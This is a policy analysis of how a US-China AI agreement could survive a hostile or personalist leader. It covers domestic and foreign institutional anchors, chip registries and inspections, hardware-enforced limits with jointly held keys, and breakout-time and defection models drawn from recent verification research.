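A leader who can disable any one institution may run out of time, votes or attention before he disables them all. Suppose an AI agreement has five anchors, and each has a 60 percent chance of failing during a hostile president's term. If they failed independently, the chance of all five failing would be only about 8 percent.

This calculation is too optimistic because a powerful leader can attack the anchors together. Suppose each anchor has a 95 percent chance of failing under half of such presidents, who dominate the government, and a 25 percent chance under the other half. The average is still 60 percent, but the chance that all five fail rises to 39 percent. Five agencies that report to the same president would therefore add much less protection than one agency, one state law, one European regulator and two groups of private plaintiffs.

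An anchor that survives must also be useful on its own. If the United States dropped an AI agreement, California could keep collecting incident reports, but Beijing would no longer receive them unless someone was still allowed to send them. A training limit that bound only companies selling in Europe would not cover military projects. Few Chinese institutions are beyond Xi's control, so domestic anchors would reassure Beijing about Washington more than they would reassure Washington about Beijing. Anchors outside both countries, such as the European market and an international body's prepaid budget, would reassure the two sides more equally.

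### The price of a deeper commitment

Like tough exit terms, strong domestic protection makes an agreement harder to conclude. Swaine's *Samsons or Methuselahs* points to two treaties that failed to get through the Senate, one on the rights of people with disabilities and one on the law of the sea. The disabilities convention won 61 votes to 38 in 2012, five short of two thirds. Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998, but it also faced opposition in the Senate, and his successor rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

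Janusch (2019), in *Wrecking Ball-In-Chief*, argues that growing polarisation pushes presidents towards executive agreements and political commitments, which their successors can easily undo. Polarisation therefore makes legal protection against reversal more necessary and harder to get. Janusch also thought that Trump seemed loyal to deals he had negotiated himself, which would reduce the need to bind him. Trump's refusal to renew the US-Mexico-Canada agreement, his own deal, has since weakened that argument.

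Beijing may object to embedding an agreement deeply in law and institutions as well. A body with independent inspectors would expose more of China's AI industry than a hotline would, and a friendly president would find it hard to relax a limit written into American law, even in return for a concession. Both governments could also fear being stuck with an outdated rule that takes two years to repeal.

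Washington and Beijing could instead sign a modest agreement first and embed it in stages. They could run the incident channel for a year as a political commitment, and Congress could then put its staff and reporting duties into law. Trump might lose interest before then, but lawmakers wouldn't necessarily need his enthusiasm. The NATO restriction passed as part of an annual defence bill, and a president can't veto one provision without vetoing the whole bill. Trump vetoed one such bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

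## What verification can do when trust in a leader fails

Laws and agencies can slow a leader who wants to drop an AI agreement, but they don't show the other side whether he is keeping it. Verification has to show this without relying on his word. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated three problems: collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures in time. The parties to an AI agreement likewise need to detect a breach, do so early enough to respond, and make a breach less rewarding.

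All of these matter if a leader cheats in secret. If he openly leaves the agreement, detection adds little because everyone already knows. Early warning keeps some value, since inspectors can record how close he is to a forbidden training run before they leave, and satellites can continue monitoring afterwards. Measures that make a breach less rewarding remain the most useful. A leader who has no idle chips, or whose chips won't run forbidden work without another government's approval, gains little when he leaves.

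### What governments could check

Frontier AI is easier to check than most software because training it takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, power and cooling.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with the chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Governments would register who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count a random sample and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. New chips would be fairly easy to track from the factory, but a first census would be harder because millions of relevant chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally.

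Outsiders can already use satellite images to track the construction of AI data centres. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, identifies the sites by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and dates each stage of construction from successive images. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites, and by November 2026 its *AI data centers* also listed a report on a Huawei site in China. Satellite evidence can also contradict what owners say. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite analysis that pointed to delays of more than three months at several American sites, which the companies denied. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside a data centre are computing.

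Inspectors could check whether a data centre has stayed within a computing limit by auditing its records. The centre would record what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust, then add up the chip-hours missing from the records. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, each of which performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the records account for 7.1 million, the remaining 100,000 could have performed about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a seventh of the 10²⁴ limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

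That draft would also require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² operations and ban groups of more than 16 high-end chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips like those in this example would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

Governments may also want to test each other's models without handing over secrets. "Confidential computing", a security feature of some recent AI chips, lets both sides approve a test, run it on private data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each kept their own data private. Harack considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models, but is not confident it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. Even a secure test can be a poor one, since Scher and Thiergart warn that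 the science of evaluating AI models is still at an early stage.

### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips. Two use separate devices, which either record data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify compliance alone, so verification could still work if one failed.

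| Method | What it can check | Readiness | If a leader ends access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling and power equipment | In use | Continues |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and projects | In use, with uncertain results | Continues |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Ready, with uncertain results | Interviews stop, and whistleblowing gets riskier |
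| Inspectors and cameras | Number and location of declared chips | Technically ready | Stops |
| Chip registry | Ownership and location | Under a year | Goes out of date |
| Confidential tests | Properties of a declared model | Demonstrated, but not secure against great powers | Stops |
| Devices added beside existing chips | Location and use of chips | Months to about three years | Reports may stop, but built-in limits may hold |
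| New security features inside chips | Location and use of chips | At least two years, plus time to replace old chips | Reports may stop, but built-in limits may hold |

Estimates for the added devices vary most. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that governments might design, build and install some of them in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a tamper-resistant version and another year to produce and install it. Their estimate is safer for planning because they assume that a major power will spend billions of dollars trying to defeat the device.

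Time alone does not bring verification closer to being ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart said secure location checks on chips were at least two years away. In April 2026, Harack still thought a complete verification system needed a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

Harack and colleagues also rated how verifiable whole agreements would be. They judged that governments could verify a shared AI project today, but could verify rules on what data centres compute only after five years of serious effort. By then, a joint system for detecting AI emergencies would rate only a "maybe", and detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to check. An incident channel needs little verification, since a warning can be useful even if the recipient can't inspect the model behind it.

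A limit on training that took effect in 2027 would therefore have to begin with inspectors and cameras, as Scher and colleagues propose, and add devices later. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about this start because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Under a personalist leader, though, relying on access is a serious weakness because the methods that need the least new technology depend most on his continued permission.

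### How much time a partner has

Whether a partner can respond in time depends on its safety margin, which is

breakout time − (detection delay + response time)

Response time here means the time a partner needs to decide what to do and then either restart its own frontier work or otherwise offset the other side's gain. If the margin is negative, the cheating side gets its advantage before its partner can offset it.

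GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, though the fastest build Finke cites took around four months. Recent large training runs have lasted up to 90 days, according to a comment from Epoch on *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*.

Suppose a partner needs three months to detect a breach and three more to respond. All figures below are in months.

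| Starting point | Building | Training | Breakout time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty land and no spare chips | 12 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Chips in storage and a very fast build | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| The same, with an algorithm that needs half the computing | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| A working data centre | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Stored chips and a fast build use up eight of the nine spare months, and a better algorithm uses up the last one. In the bottom row, faster detection alone would not be enough. Even if inspectors noticed the breach within a week, the partner would be about a week too late, because its response takes three months. If it could respond in one month, it would have nearly two months to spare.

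Unfortunately, a partner that can restart quickly can also break out of the agreement quickly. If Washington kept spare chips and a team on standby, it would be less worried about Beijing's intentions, but Beijing would have a reason to worry about Washington's.

The largest sites are faster still. Epoch AI lists one, built for Anthropic and Amazon, with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the chip speed assumed above, the whole site could perform that many operations in three weeks. It would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about an hour, though passing the limit wouldn't by itself give a decisive lead. Future runs may take longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold each year, but expects little benefit from runs longer than about nine months.

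Some physical changes can lengthen breakout time. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't be combined efficiently for a large training run. They want safeguards in general to make a forbidden run take at least 100 times as long, so a three-month run would take 25 years. Weaker measures could still help, especially in combination.

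The margin can also shrink while everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan models a pause in which both countries stop improving AI but continue to acquire computing power, which doubles every six months. The country that is behind starts with a six-month lag. If it resumes work in secret, it needs the following time to catch up with the paused leader:

- 12 months if it starts on the first day of the pause
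- 8.6 months if it starts after a year
- 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

The gap between the two countries' models is the same in each case. A partner that takes six months to detect and respond is therefore safe at the start but too slow by the end of the second year. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months from the start.

Gan chose many of the model's inputs for illustration, so the results aren't forecasts, but they show why negotiators should plan to revise the inspection schedule over time. A limit on buying chips would slow the loss of warning time.

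### How a breach changes the race

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, examines putting a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report breaches by confirming what the chip had done, and prevent them by stopping the chip from doing something forbidden.

Aarne and Petrie first ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each. If one defects, both race, and the winner gets V, provided that the race doesn't end in catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Let c be the chance of catastrophe in a race and q the chance that whoever defects first would win if there were no catastrophe. A leader keeps the agreement if

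V(1 − c)q < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. A leader then defects only if he thinks going first gives him more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If partners notice at once and respond, an otherwise even race stays close to 50–50, and defecting is worth about 0.68 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), compared with 1 for cooperating. If secrecy raises his chance to 80 percent, defecting is worth 1.08, and the agreement fails. So for a given value of winning and risk of catastrophe, the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest head start.

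But V is whatever the leader thinks winning is worth, and under personalist rule few people can make him reconsider. If he values it at 3, he defects whenever his chance of winning exceeds 37 percent. In a race between equals, instant detection wouldn't stop him, though a greater fear of catastrophe could. Aarne and Petrie state that no head start would tempt a leader to defect once c, the risk of catastrophe, exceeds 1/V, but the threshold that follows from their inequality is 1 − 1/V. For a leader with V = 3, the risk would have to exceed 67 percent, not 33.

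As the paper acknowledges, the model also makes agreements look somewhat safer than they are, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Most leaders would rather lose to a rival than lose control of AI altogether, so racing is more appealing than the formula implies.

### Holding the keys together

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to use the devices. In one, a verification-only agreement, the chips can run anything but report what they run. If one government stops reporting, the other can drop its own limits the same day, which keeps the first defector's advantage small. But both sides then have huge stocks of unrestricted chips, so the race that follows could be very fast and dangerous.

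The alternative to trusting a leader is to build the agreement's rules into the chips and require every major party to sign any change to them with its own cryptographic key. No leader could then unlock his country's chips by announcing that he had left the agreement. He could manufacture new chips without the built-in rules, but that would take time and give others a chance to react.

Aarne and Petrie think the verification-only version would probably be more stable, because if one side secretly found a flaw in binding devices, it could race while its rival's chips remained locked. That judgement makes sense if the main danger is secret cheating, but jointly held keys look better if it is a president who suddenly and publicly quits the agreement, because they deny him an immediate gain.

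Rules enforced by AI chips could also give a transactional leader something new to bargain with. To keep the rules current, each version might expire after, say, three months, and chips without a valid version would shut down. If every party had to approve each renewal, one leader could threaten to shut down everybody's AI unless he got a concession. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the parties, or even one party, extend the existing rules. If the only parties are the United States and China, a majority means both, so the threat is removed only if either one can extend the rules alone. That would keep the old limits in force without letting either side loosen them.

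No such system exists for the world's AI chips. Harack and colleagues note that building new features into chips would probably require help from Nvidia and Huawei. Each government would also want proof that the other hadn't added a hidden function. Neither Trump nor Xi seems likely to give the other a veto over his country's most advanced computers unless both are badly frightened.

### When a leader withdraws consent

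Iran removed inspectors' cameras and Putin ended New START inspections while still claiming some commitment to the underlying agreements. A leader could do the same under an AI agreement. Satellites and spies would remain, but Harack and colleagues doubt they could reliably reveal the details of what a rival's data centres compute.

If a leader refuses inspections, the other parties can at least see the refusal. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a failure to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself. Negotiators could add a deadline, so that a government would be in breach if a data centre stayed closed to inspectors for 14 days. Partners would then not have to prove what was happening inside, and a leader couldn't let inspections quietly lapse.

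### Evidence that leaders don't want

Good intelligence doesn't help if a leader rejects it. In January 2019 American intelligence chiefs told the Senate that Iran was still complying with the main terms of the nuclear deal. Trump called them naive and suggested they "go back to school". In August 2025 his defence secretary dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had earlier contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. Officials who owe their jobs to a leader may learn from such cases to withhold unwelcome findings about a friendly partner.

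A leader who wants to leave an agreement can also exaggerate the evidence against his partner. In March 2003 UN inspectors reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States invaded that month. Baker and colleagues note that national intelligence is harder for outsiders to verify than other evidence. Inspection records and signed reports from devices would be easier to share. If inspectors sent them to several governments and selected legislators at the same time, it would be harder for any one leader to hide or invent a violation.

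### From proof to response

The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty more than four years before Trump gave notice of withdrawal. A delay that long would exceed every margin in the breakout table many times over.

In Gan's model, whether detection deters a leader from cheating depends on how he expects the other government to respond. Each government gets a payoff of 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for a successful secret breakout and 1 for an open race. If a leader expects the other government to restart its programme when it catches him before his breakout succeeds, he will comply as long as the chance of being caught by then is at least 32 percent. If he valued a successful breakout at 7 instead, that chance would have to be at least 75 percent. If he believed the other government would do nothing, no level of detection would deter him.

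The partner's threat to restart is believable only if racing is better for it than sitting still. In Gan's main example, racing is worth 1 to the partner and sitting still is worth 0.6. Gan also considers a much more dangerous race, with an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. In that case, the leading country would rather wait than race at the start of the pause, even after proving that its rival had cheated. Its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. A leader who is terrified of AI may therefore keep his own promises but fail to deter a rival who is less afraid.

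Governments could avoid relying on that threat by preparing responses that don't make AI more dangerous, such as sanctions or the loss of trade benefits. Those also require someone to act, and American officials' decision to shelve sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacking suggests that a trade deal can easily prevent it. An agreement could make the penalty automatic, with trade benefits ending 30 days after inspectors reported a serious breach unless the injured government chose to keep them in place. A president could still overlook the breach, but he would have to sign the order himself, and Congress and other governments would already have the inspectors' report.
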